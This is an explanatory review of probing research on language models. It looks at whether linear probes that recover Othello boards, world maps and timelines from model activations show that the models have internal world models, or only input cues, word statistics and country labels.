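Here A holds the activations and yₛ holds the labels of square s over the training positions. The matrix in front of yₛ is the same for every square, so two squares that usually have similar labels will tend to have similar weights, whatever network produced A. Neighbouring squares tend to have similar labels. Every new disc has to touch an opposing one, so the occupied area spreads outwards from the centre, and neighbouring discs often flip together.

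The effect does not require a network. If A contained only random numbers, the weights would be useless for predicting the board, but with 512 numbers per position their directions would still roughly reflect which squares have similar labels. The weights would be small, but a plot that scales its axes to fit the data would hide this. The probes of Li and colleagues were classifiers, so the formula does not apply to them exactly, but they were trained on the same correlated labels. Li and colleagues suggest that the grid may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares.

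The plot for the trained network is clearer, so the model may still contribute something. Lee and colleagues drew a newer picture from the square vectors in their own probe using Isomap, which is designed to preserve distances along a curved surface. The result is saddle-shaped, with the rows in order along one curve and the columns along another. As a control, they used artificial codes of the same positions, which contain nothing from the model. These codes reproduced less than half of the link between the board's layout and the square vectors. A grid in the weights is therefore some evidence about the model, but only to the extent that it is clearer than the grid from such a control.

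### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Untrained networks show that some of the answer survives in the input, but not which part of the input gives it away. In *How High Is 0.6?*, the independent researcher Pranjal Garg proposes choosing a set of simple cues in advance and measuring how well they predict the target without the model. Let T be the target, such as a longitude, let O be the chosen cues, and let I be the full input. The floor and ceiling are

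floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is the variance of the target, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains once the cues are known. The floor is thus the highest R² that any predictor could reach from the cues alone, and the ceiling is the highest that any predictor could reach from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom. Garg then expresses a probe's score as a share of that gap:

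U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means that the probe does no better than the cues, and a U of 1 means that it recovers everything the input determines. If the cues already predict longitude with an R² of 0.6, a probe that also scores 0.6 is no evidence that the model added anything, though the same score would be impressive if the cues predicted nothing. U can be negative, because a probe may miss even the simple cues.

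Headroom, the gap between what the cues reveal and what the full input reveals, can disappear because the cues already determine almost everything or because the full input reveals very little. Early in an Othello game, few discs have flipped, so remembering who played where gives almost the whole board. With maps, the name of an obscure building may not be enough for anyone to locate it.

### A board on which discs never flip

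For Othello, Garg used accuracy in place of R² and set the ceiling to exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. The data came from 1,000 random games, with eight positions from each. Garg trained linear and nonlinear predictors on three sets of cues, each of which includes the one before it:

1. The square's position and the number of moves played.
2. Whether the square was one of the last four played, who played it, and how far it is from the latest move.
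3. Whether anyone has ever played the square, who did so, and how long ago.

None of these cues requires flipping a disc. The richest set amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. After the opening move C5, that board has one error:

```
   Real board         Without flips
   3 4 5 6            3 4 5 6
C  . . B .         C  . . B .
D  . B B .         D  . B W .
E  . W B .         E  . W B .
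F  . . . .         F  . . . .
```

D5 started white and should now be black. The other 63 squares are correct, so at this stage an accuracy of 98.4% would not show that a model had computed any flips. Errors accumulate as the game goes on. Garg's predictors can do slightly better than this frozen board because they learn from the training games how often discs of a certain age and position have changed colour.

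A predictor given only the simplest cues labels squares with 62% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues got a similar baseline, 61.8%, by choosing each square's most common label at each move. Adding the recent moves raises accuracy to 66%, and adding the full history of who played where raises it to 80%. With the full history, the predictor identifies the empty squares but gets the colour right on only 64% of the occupied ones.

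The linear black/white probe falls below this floor, at 0.74:

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

In the relative encoding, a linear probe on the same model reaches 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. U is 0.92 when computed from the unrounded scores. The table gives U for each set of cues.

| Cues used for the floor | Floor | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
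| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Also recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Also who played each square | 0.80 (0.81 for mine/theirs) | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The same linear black/white probe looks moderately successful against the weakest floor and worthless against the strongest. The relative probe scores above 0.9 in every row, so its success does not depend on which of these cues is chosen.

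The U of −0.30 exaggerates the black/white probe's failure, since it compares a linear probe with a nonlinear predictor. When Garg used linear predictors for both, the floor fell to 0.76 and U rose to −0.07. The probe still does no better than the cues.

Garg confirmed this by giving a linear probe both the cues and the activations, following a method that John Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021. Adding the activations barely changed black/white accuracy (0.768 to 0.767) but raised mine/theirs accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989. A linear probe can therefore recover what the flips add to the board in the mine/theirs encoding, but not in the black/white encoding.

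The nonlinear probe's U of 0.45 is probably too low. Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square, and it reached an accuracy of 0.89, compared with the 0.983 that Li and colleagues reported. Their score would give a U of about 0.9 against the same floor, although their positions were sampled differently.

Even the floor that uses the most cues leaves out those that involve flips. A predictor that used rules of thumb, such as "a move at the end of a line usually flips the disc next to it", would set a higher floor. Researchers have found local rules of this kind inside Othello-GPT, so a high U shows that the model tracks the effects of flips but doesn't show that it applies the exact flipping rule.

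### Maps from spelling

For places and dates, Garg used the spelling of the name as the cue. The predictors received counts of every run of two to four characters in the name. "Iowa", for example, contains "Io", "ow", "wa", "Iow", "owa" and "Iowa". They learned which runs go with which coordinates solely from the probe's own training examples. Garg used the same 186,669 names and the same training and test split as Gurnee and Tegmark, and compared the results with those of the published linear probes on Llama-2.

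| Dataset | Spelling floor, R² (95% interval) | U, 7B model | U, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44 to 0.48) | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.37) | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.28) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) | 0.21 | 0.54 |

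An R² of 0.61 for world places is high for a method that uses only spelling. Spelling helps because names follow the languages of their regions, and some include a state or province. A map drawn from these predictions would look somewhat like the world, but much blurrier than the published one. If the longitudes had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error would be about 44 degrees from spelling and 21 degrees from the largest model's activations. Spelling accounts for a large part of the raw score, but the model clearly adds something.

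The input also gives away part of the US map, sometimes through cues less obvious than a state's name. The dataset includes ZIP codes, whose first digit rises from 0 in the Northeast to 9 on the West Coast, so a predictor could learn something about longitude from the digits alone.

For New York City, by contrast, the published scores were 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 for the largest, against a floor of 0.33. The first score is below the floor's 95% interval and the second is inside it. Garg attributes the high floor to borough names and numbers in the place names. These scores don't show whether a model has a map of the city or has only kept track of such words and numbers.

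Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probes scored even lower on the New York data, at 0.20 and 0.31, so a more powerful probe would not obviously help. They also trained linear probes with one borough left out at a time. The average proximity error for places in the missing borough was between 0.43 and 0.47, when random guessing gives 0.5. Both results are consistent with the probe relying on words specific to each borough, but also with the model containing very little information about these places.

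A probe can score below the floor even though the model received the whole name, because the probe reads only the activation at the last token. The model may not have kept every detail of the spelling there, or not in a form that a linear probe can use. Such a score means that this probe provides no evidence for a map of New York, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks one.

### Timelines from spelling

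Names also contain clues about dates. "Blanche of Castile" sounds more medieval than "Carl Sagan", and spelling alone predicts a historical figure's year of death with an R² of 0.60. The largest model's probe scored 0.83 for historical figures, close to its 0.89 for songs, films and books. But it closed only 58% of the gap between the spelling-only score and a perfect score for historical figures, compared with 86% for the creative works.

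Part of this difference may arise because Gurnee and Tegmark kept each creator's works together when splitting the data, so a spelling predictor could not use the release dates of some Beatles songs to predict those of others in the test. Garg suggests this is one reason the floor is only 0.16. The floor is imprecise, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.28, but across that range U only varies from 0.71 to 0.78 for the smallest model and from 0.85 to 0.88 for the largest.

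Headlines often mention subjects that were in the news for only a short time. One in the dataset describes pilgrims as "Socially Distanced", which almost certainly places it in 2020. The smallest model's probe scored 0.56 on headlines, not far above the floor of 0.45, so its timeline could largely come from such phrases. They account less well for the largest model's score of 0.75. But that model may just know more about when events happened, and a U of 0.54 does not show that it places them on a single timeline.

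### Choosing the ceiling and the cues

These values of U are approximate because Garg could not measure the ceiling for places and dates, which is the highest score that someone with complete knowledge of the world could achieve from the name alone. Garg therefore set it to 1, although some names are ambiguous and a headline rarely determines its exact date. Setting the ceiling too high makes positive values of U too low. If the true ceiling for headlines were 0.85, the largest model's U would rise from 0.54 to about 0.75.

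The floor may be too low, which would make U too high. Garg's predictors had a limited number of examples to learn from, and better predictors might get more out of the same names. If one reached 0.75 for world places, the largest model's U would fall from 0.77 to about 0.64. Since errors in the floor and the ceiling push U in opposite directions, and nobody knows their sizes, small differences in U between datasets mean little. When a probe scores no better than the floor, as in New York, the comparison doesn't depend on the ceiling.

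The choice of cues matters most, and it depends on the question. A floor based on spelling tests whether the model adds anything to the letters of the name. Testing whether the model adds anything to a list of countries, or to statistics about which words occur together, would require a different and probably higher floor. Garg recommends choosing the cues before looking at the probe's scores and, if no single choice is obvious, reporting several floors from weak to strong. Otherwise a researcher could make almost any probe look good or bad by picking a convenient floor afterwards.

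## Maps from word vectors and from country labels

Spelling is a weak baseline because the letters of a place's name carry no information about what people write about the place. Static word embeddings capture much of that information. They give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that occur near it. Researchers drew maps from such statistics years before anyone probed a large language model. A probe on a language model may therefore recover little more than associations between words. If the model stores only which country each place is in, the probe itself may also supply much of the geography.

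### Maps from newspapers and a novel

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, started from the idea that texts tend to mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts. They studied 50 large US cities using samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s, each with three to five million words. They used latent semantic analysis (LSA), which gives words similar vectors if they appear in similar paragraphs, to score the similarity of every pair of cities. Multidimensional scaling then placed the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together.

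Unlike a map drawn with a probe, this one was made without the real coordinates, so the method does not determine which way is north or east. Louwerse and Zwaan scored the map with a regression that first shifts, turns and rescales it to fit the real one. The correlation was 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. Squaring these correlations shows that the newspapers accounted for between 8% and 28% of the variation in the cities' positions.

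That is a poor map, though 28 students in Memphis who marked the same cities on a sheet of paper scored only 0.56 on this measure. When the researchers checked longitude and latitude separately, the correlations were above 0.8 for the students and 0.29 to 0.61 for the newspapers. Some of the similarities also had nothing to do with geography. "New York" and "New Orleans" scored 0.88 out of 1, presumably in part because both contain "new".

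News stories often open with a city and its state, which alone could produce a map. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the test on a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other. The correlation was 0.32, so the effect does not depend on newspapers or on LSA.

*Grounding the Ungrounded* (Recchia and Louwerse, 2014) raised the average correlation to about 0.66 with better settings, such as leaving out very short articles. It then added the true locations of 1,283 other US towns. For each of the 50 cities, it took the towns most strongly associated with that city in web text, dropped outliers and averaged the coordinates of the rest. The correlations rose to between 0.78 and 0.91. This version used far more text, but it also used known coordinates, which help in the way that training labels help a probe. A map made with known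 coordinates should look better than one made without them, even if the underlying statistics contain no more information.

Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh tried the approach on an invented world in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012). The pattern of which cities occur together in Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth, plausibly because neighbouring places appear close together in a story about travellers. People who had read the books placed the cities in much the same positions as people who had memorised a map. The text statistics predicted the readers' estimates better than they predicted the estimates of those who had studied the map.

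### Word vectors on a globe

*Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) used essentially the modern probe, a ridge regression from word vectors to points on a globe. It fitted the regression on 124 cities and tested it on 316 others. The best vectors, made with LSA from Wikipedia, had an average error of 1,437 kilometres. Random placement would give about 10,007 kilometres, a quarter of the Earth's circumference. Of the 10 cities that the regression placed nearest to a given city, about four were truly among its 10 nearest, compared with fewer than one by chance.

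Most of the other vectors that Konkol and colleagues tested also put about 90% of the cities within 2,500 kilometres of their true positions. Many of the worst errors were for cities that share a name with someone or something more famous. The vector for Kobe reflects the basketball player Kobe Bryant as well as the Japanese city, and the one for Bismarck reflects the German chancellor. The conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers used only cities with one-word names and removed ambiguous ones where they noticed them. They also trained the regression on well-known cities from all parts of the world.

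*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared Word2Vec, a standard set of static word vectors, with the early language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. When a linear probe predicted the cities' coordinates, the average error was 3,447 kilometres for Word2Vec, 3,077 for the larger version of BERT and 4,498 for GPT-2. Shuffling the coordinates gave errors of around 6,900 kilometres. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec had the lowest average error, 2,612 kilometres. The predictions were usually good enough to identify the continent but not much more, and overall the language models did no better than the word vectors.

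Gurnee and Tegmark knew of these studies but considered their own evidence much stronger. They objected that the earlier text-based maps covered only a few hundred well-known cities and gave fairly weak correlations. They attributed the limited results of Liétard and colleagues to the small size of the language models. Their objection to the earlier maps fits the newspaper maps well, but an average error of 1,437 kilometres is not obviously weak. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test word vectors on their own data, so they could not show how much better Llama-2 was.

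### The same places, without the language model

Elan Barenholtz made this comparison in *World Properties without World Models*. Barenholtz used Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, the same split into training and test items, and the same kind of linear probe, but replaced the model's activations with static word vectors. The vector for a name such as "Caspian Sea" was the average of the vectors for its words, so word order made no difference, and no network processed the name.

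Predictions from three standard sets of word vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, had an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz also extracted new activations from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Predictions from these scored 0.87 and 0.78, almost exactly matching the published results, so a change in method does not explain the gap between the model and the word vectors.

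Part of this gap may arise because an average of word vectors doesn't identify a particular place. The average for "Dallas County" reflects how people write about any Dallas and any county. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors are also static, but each belongs to one identified place or person. The table compares them with the other representations on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector.

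| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
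| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For year of death, the difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama-2 is too small to be reliable. For places, the entity vectors match Pythia's R², but their median error is twice as large. This is possible because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can outweigh many good ones. Pythia probably places most items more precisely but makes more extreme mistakes, perhaps by confusing one place with another. R² alone does not show this difference, which matters a good deal for a map.

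The comparison favours the entity vectors in one respect, because each vector already belongs to a specific place, while a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied the list of places. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that fixed associations can support a probe of this quality, not as a fair competitor to a transformer.

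Most of Llama-2's improvement over static word vectors comes from the model's processing of the place name. Its activations have 4,096 numbers, compared with 300 for the static vectors, but this explains little of the improvement, because reducing the activations to 300 principal components lowered R² by only 0.01 or 0.02. Barenholtz also averaged the vectors that Llama-2 assigns to a name's tokens before any attention takes place. These averages gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the static vectors.

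### Three maps side by side

Barenholtz mapped the held-out places at their true locations and at the locations decoded from three representations: word averages, entity vectors and Llama-2's activations. On every map, each place is coloured by its true continent. The entity vectors give a blurrier version of the layout recovered from Llama-2's activations.

Some differences between such maps follow from their R² scores. Least-squares predictions bunch towards the average when the input is less informative, and their spread is roughly √R² times the true spread. At an R² of 0.61, the decoded latitudes should have about 78% of their true spread, so the map looks squashed as well as blurred. At 0.89, they should have about 94%. One map can therefore look more complete than another because it estimates the same coarse facts more accurately, without any new kind of information.

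To see which associations a probe could use, Barenholtz measured how similar about 16,000 common words were to every place name, then tested whether each word's similarity rose or fell from west to east or from south to north. Names of places farther east were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred", while those farther west were more similar to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". The words associated with the south included "mozambican", "australians" and "dengue". Those associated with the north, including "theorem", "xerox" and "caterpillar", were harder to interpret.

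These are the most extreme of thousands of correlations, so some odd entries are likely. The strongest reached 0.45, although none of the words is a coordinate. British spelling can indicate longitude because India, Australia and Britain all lie east of the United States, but it is almost no help in telling whether a town is in eastern or western India.

Barenholtz then tested how much different groups of words contributed by deleting the directions that their vectors span. Deleting the directions for country names lowered the R² for latitude by 0.095, about three times as much as deleting those for comparable random words. For longitude, the loss was 0.091, against 0.055 for random words. Deleting the directions for compass terms made no reliable difference. Most of the signal remained without the country names, so it must be spread over a large part of the vocabulary.

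The probe on Llama-2 seems to rely heavily on the same kind of information. Barenholtz predicted the model's activations from the static vectors and subtracted the predicted part. This removed at most a third of the variation in the activations, but the R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Subtracting an equally large part in random directions hardly changed the R². Much of the decoded map would look the same whether Llama-2 stores word associations or locations, because both would vary with a place's country. The overlap therefore does not show that the model stores word associations instead of locations.

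### A map made of country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out how a probe could draw a world map from a model that contains no geography. Suppose an activation consists of three numbers: s is 1 for places in Spain, k is 1 for places in Kenya, and j is 1 for places in Japan. Each is 0 otherwise. Nothing in these numbers indicates that Spain is nearer to Kenya than to Japan. But a probe trained on true coordinates can learn the average position of each country:

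latitude = 40s + 0k + 36j

longitude = −4s + 38k + 136j

Here is what it would do with six invented towns.

| Town | Activation (s, k, j) | True position | Decoded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valdora, Spain | (1, 0, 0) | 43° N, 6° W | 40° N, 4° W |
| Montesil, Spain | (1, 0, 0) | 37° N, 2° W | 40° N, 4° W |
| Karambu, Kenya | (0, 1, 0) | 3° N, 36° E | 0°, 38° E |
| Pwanisa, Kenya | (0, 1, 0) | 3° S, 40° E | 0°, 38° E |
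| Kitamori, Japan | (0, 0, 1) | 40° N, 141° E | 36° N, 136° E |
| Minasaki, Japan | (0, 0, 1) | 32° N, 131° E | 36° N, 136° E |

On these towns, the R² is 0.97 for latitude and above 0.99 for longitude, even though the probe can't distinguish between the two towns in any country. All the geography is in the probe's weights, which come from the labels. The probe can also do well on towns it wasn't trained on, so testing it on held-out places doesn't expose the problem. With about 200 countries and a little noise, the dots would spread out and form recognisable continents.

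Barenholtz measured how well the correct country alone predicts location in the real data by giving every test place the average coordinates of its country in the training data. This method reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the probe on any Llama-2 model. The largest model's R² of 0.91 is therefore not evidence that it stores anything finer than the country.

The high score does not show that Llama-2 stores country labels. Most countries are small compared with the world, so any division into a few hundred compact regions would capture most of the variation in position. The result for dates is even less informative. Knowing the century of a person's death gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding, because a century is short compared with the almost 3,000 years the dataset covers.

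A better test is whether the probe puts places in the right order within a country, where country labels don't help. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates and correlated what was left. The correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia, and only 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Llama-2's predictions contain some order within countries, but not much. Replacing each of its predictions with the average prediction for the same country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, because the scatter within countries added more error than the correct ordering removed.

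### Leaving out a country

In the example with three countries, labels alone would not locate the Japanese towns if the probe's training data included no places in Japan. The number j would be 0 for every training place, so the ridge penalty would keep the weight on j at zero. The probe would then put both Japanese towns at its default position. For a probe with a constant term and equal numbers of Spanish and Kenyan training places, that is the midpoint of the two countries, at 20° N, 17° E, in northern Chad.

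Gurnee and Tegmark used this idea for a block holdout. They trained the probe without one country, tested it on places in that country, and repeated this for each country. They did the same for US states, New York boroughs and periods of time. The table gives the average proximity error for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, which is the share of predictions that land closer to the true place than the prediction for that place does. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5.

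| Block | Block included in training | Block left out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century of death | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade of release | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year of headline | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for countries more than doubles but stays far below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. That comparison makes the result look better than it is, because a probe that put every unfamiliar country in the middle of the map would usually beat random guessing too. A circle centered on a place and passing through the middle of the map contains fewer than half of the dots, unless they are very unevenly spread. The score for such a fixed guess would be a more suitable baseline, but Gurnee and Tegmark do not report it.

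In their plots, the left-out countries tended to lie in the right direction from the average of the training places but at the wrong distance. They took this as further, though weak, evidence that the model represents space in its own coordinates. If the model held only unrelated country labels, every left-out country would appear in the same spot, so the result counts against the simplest version of the artifact.

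It doesn't rule out labels for larger regions. A model might store "Iberian", "Mediterranean" or "Portuguese-speaking" as well as "in Portugal", and a probe that learned the regional labels from Spain, Italy and Brazil would place Portugal roughly correctly. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features could explain their results. They suspect something similar, that the model represents each position as a mixture of nearby reference points on a mesh with several levels of detail.

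Time periods are an easier test, because when a century is missing from the training data, the centuries before and after it are usually included. A figure who died in the 1600s shares some vocabulary with people of the 1500s and some with people of the 1700s, which is enough to place that person between them.

### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz also removed the neighbours by leaving out each of five continents in turn. Every representation then did worse than always guessing the average location of the test places. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when the test places came from all continents. The word vectors scored between −0.40 and −0.94. The entity vectors had the best latitude score, −0.03, and scored −0.68 on longitude.

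Gurnee and Tegmark call the generalisation to new countries clearly better than random, while Barenholtz finds that no representation generalises well to new continents. These results don't conflict, because a missing country lies among others that the probe has learned, whereas for a missing continent the probe must often predict coordinates outside the range of its training data. The measures also differ. If the predictions for a whole continent are shifted 40 degrees in the same direction, R² falls sharply, even though the places may keep their relative positions. Proximity error is less sensitive to such a shift because it compares each error with the spacing of the other predictions.

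The result for longitude is also weaker evidence against an internal map than it looks, because even a model with a perfect globe could fail this test. Imagine training places spread evenly along the equator from 0° to 150° E, and a model whose activations contain their exact positions on the globe, cos(longitude) and sin(longitude). The best linear fit is approximately

predicted longitude = 75° + 68° · sin(longitude − 75°)

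Within the training range, this is never off by more than about 10 degrees. But at 90° W, roughly the longitude of Memphis, it gives 57° E, an error of 147 degrees. When Barenholtz left out the Americas, Llama-2's median error for them was 152.5 degrees. A linear probe that extends a flat longitude scale around a globe would be expected to produce an error of that size, whether or not the model has a good map. Globe coordinates would remove this problem.

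Latitude does not wrap around, so wrapping cannot explain the errors there. With Oceania left out of the probe's training data, Llama-2's median error in latitude was 54 degrees, enough to move Sydney from 34° S to about 20° N. The median error in longitude was 148 degrees, which would put Sydney close to the longitude of London if the error runs westwards. Both shifts make sense if the probe has learned from other continents that places described in English-language terms tend to be in Britain or North America. The probe would then be using a region's language as a proxy for its position.

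### The model's lead over word vectors

Llama-2 still does better than the static vectors by more than chance can explain. Its R² is 0.28 to 0.41 higher than GloVe's on coordinates and year of death, and the lead remained when Barenholtz resampled whole countries or centuries. Half of its predictions fall within 758 kilometres of the true place, which is close enough to begin to distinguish parts of larger countries. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, Llama-2 kept an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors fell below zero.

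The activations also contain more detail about locations within countries than the standard probe recovers. Barenholtz removed everything that a linear function of the country label could predict and trained a new probe on the remainder. Differences between countries account for most of the variation, so the new probe's R² could not have exceeded about 0.04, and it was at most 0.01. Within countries, however, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the standard probe. Fitting the differences between countries apparently made the standard probe less accurate within them.

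Country labels cannot produce these correlations, although labels for smaller regions might. A probe could use the state in names such as "Iowa's Dallas County" to arrange places within the United States. The word vectors also contain part of the local order. When Barenholtz removed that part too, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing an equally large random part left them almost unchanged. The remaining correlations are the best evidence in these comparisons for geographic information beyond country labels and static associations. They come from the 7-billion-parameter model, and Barenholtz did not test the 70-billion-parameter model whose map Gurnee and Tegmark printed.

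## Why word statistics and plotting methods produce lines, circles and grids

The word counts behind static vectors are enough to reproduce much of the decoded map and timeline. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain why such counts lead to recognisable shapes. They assume that how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance in time or space between the things the words name. January and March should then be as strongly associated as August and October, because both pairs are two months apart.

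Their measure of the association between words i and j is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

Here P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P_i P_j is that probability if the words were unrelated. M is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 for a pair that does so twice as often. Standard word-vector algorithms approximately learn vectors whose products reproduce M, keeping its strongest patterns when the vectors have too few dimensions to fit them all, so the word counts determine the shape before training.

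### Twelve months on a circle

Suppose a month's association with itself is 1 and the association halves with each month of separation, counting the short way round the year. December and January then score 1/2, and January and July score 1/64. These values are invented, but Karkada and colleagues found a similar exponential decline in Wikipedia.

Number the months from 0 to 11 and give month i the value cos(30°·i). Then replace each month's value with the sum of all twelve values, weighted by their association with that month. The two months that lie s steps away on either side contribute

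C(s)·[cos(30°(i+s)) + cos(30°(i−s))] = 2C(s)·cos(30°s)·cos(30°i)

where C(s) is the association at distance s. Every contribution contains cos(30°·i), so the weighted sum is the original pattern multiplied by a constant. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of the matrix M, and the constant is its eigenvalue. PCA plots the data along these patterns, starting with the largest eigenvalue.

The patterns cos(30°i) and sin(30°i), where i is the month number, both have an eigenvalue of 1.98, so they have equal weight. Using them as coordinates spaces the months evenly around a circle. A pattern with the same value for every month has a larger eigenvalue, 2.95, but PCA removes it by subtracting the average first.

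The remaining patterns are faster waves, which repeat two to six times a year. In this example they account for 56% of the variance among the vectors, so the flat circle shows less than half of it. In a three-dimensional plot, the wave that repeats twice a year bends the circle into a saddle shape.

### Years that bend into an arch

Years do not wrap around. Take five years, 25 years apart, and let the association again halve with each step. PCA then gives these coordinates:

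| Year | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −0.62 | −0.43 |
| 1925 | −0.48 | 0.15 |
| 1950 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1975 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 2000 | 0.62 | −0.43 |

The first component rises from 1900 to 2000, so it puts the years in order. The second is highest in the middle and lowest at the ends, which bends the line into an arch.

The line bends because years that are far apart are all roughly equally unrelated. The distance between two vectors here is √(2 − 2C), which is 1.00 for years one step apart, 1.22 for two steps, 1.32 for three and 1.37 for four. On a straight line with equal steps, years four steps apart would be at a distance of 4.

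With many closely spaced years, the components become sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency. Karkada and colleagues derive their sizes:

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

Here k_n is the frequency of the nth wave, and σ is larger when the association declines more slowly. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes, so they appear in later components, which most plots leave out. A plot of the leading components therefore looks smooth.

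### Tests on months, years and states

To test these predictions, the researchers counted word pairs in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and estimated the rate of decline from the counts. The months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open loop, both in Wikipedia word vectors and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not their absolute sizes.

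Some deviations from these shapes have clear causes. "May" lies off the circle in the word vectors because it is also a common verb. In the language model, this distortion fades over the layers if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which appear in an unusually large number of Wikipedia articles. Gemma also processes years digit by digit, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar even though the years are a century apart.

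For places, the researchers used the 48 contiguous US states and assumed that the association between two states declines with the distance between their centres. The states don't form a regular lattice, so the researchers calculated the patterns numerically. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the country, and similar ones appeared in word vectors, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma. This test is looser than the one for months because the researchers chose the rate of decline by eye and left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia. They also drew every state in its true position and coloured it by the pattern's value, so the only result on their maps is the smooth change of colour.

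A linear probe can approximate latitude by adding these waves together, although latitude is not one of them. For an idealised periodic lattice, the researchers prove a bound on the squared error that falls roughly as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. The probe can recover coordinates even if no direction in the vectors represents latitude or longitude alone. A sum of waves that fits one part of the world may not fit the rest, which may be part of why probes fail on continents left out of their training data.

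### A circle without the months' own statistics

Karkada and colleagues then removed the evidence that seems most important for the circle by setting M to 0 for every pair of months, as if months occurred together only by chance. This edit to the matrix left every other count unchanged, including counts from sentences that mention two months, although their abstract describes it as removing all such sentences. The months still formed a circle in the right order in a PCA that excluded "May".

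The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The word vectors had 1,000 numbers each for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, so they could keep only the strongest patterns in the matrix. Changing the few entries that link two months hardly affects patterns that involve thousands of words. In a smaller test, the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not give the right order.

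The researchers explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each word i has a season t_i in which it is most common:

P(i | t) = P(i)·[1 + g(t − t_i)]

The function g is highest at zero and falls on both sides. If words depend on the season but are otherwise independent, averaging over the year makes the association between any two of them depend only on the gap between their seasons, which is the symmetry the theory started from.

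This result doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. Counting pairs of words is enough to produce the circle, so a model doesn't need to reason about the calendar. But the counts have this form because the seasons affect what people write about, so the statistics contain some information about the process that produced the text. The same is true of dates and places. Recovering that information is still much less than having a model of how the process works. A circle of months does not show that a model can work out which month comes five months after November, although Karkada and colleagues cite separate studies in which language models use circular structure for this kind of arithmetic.

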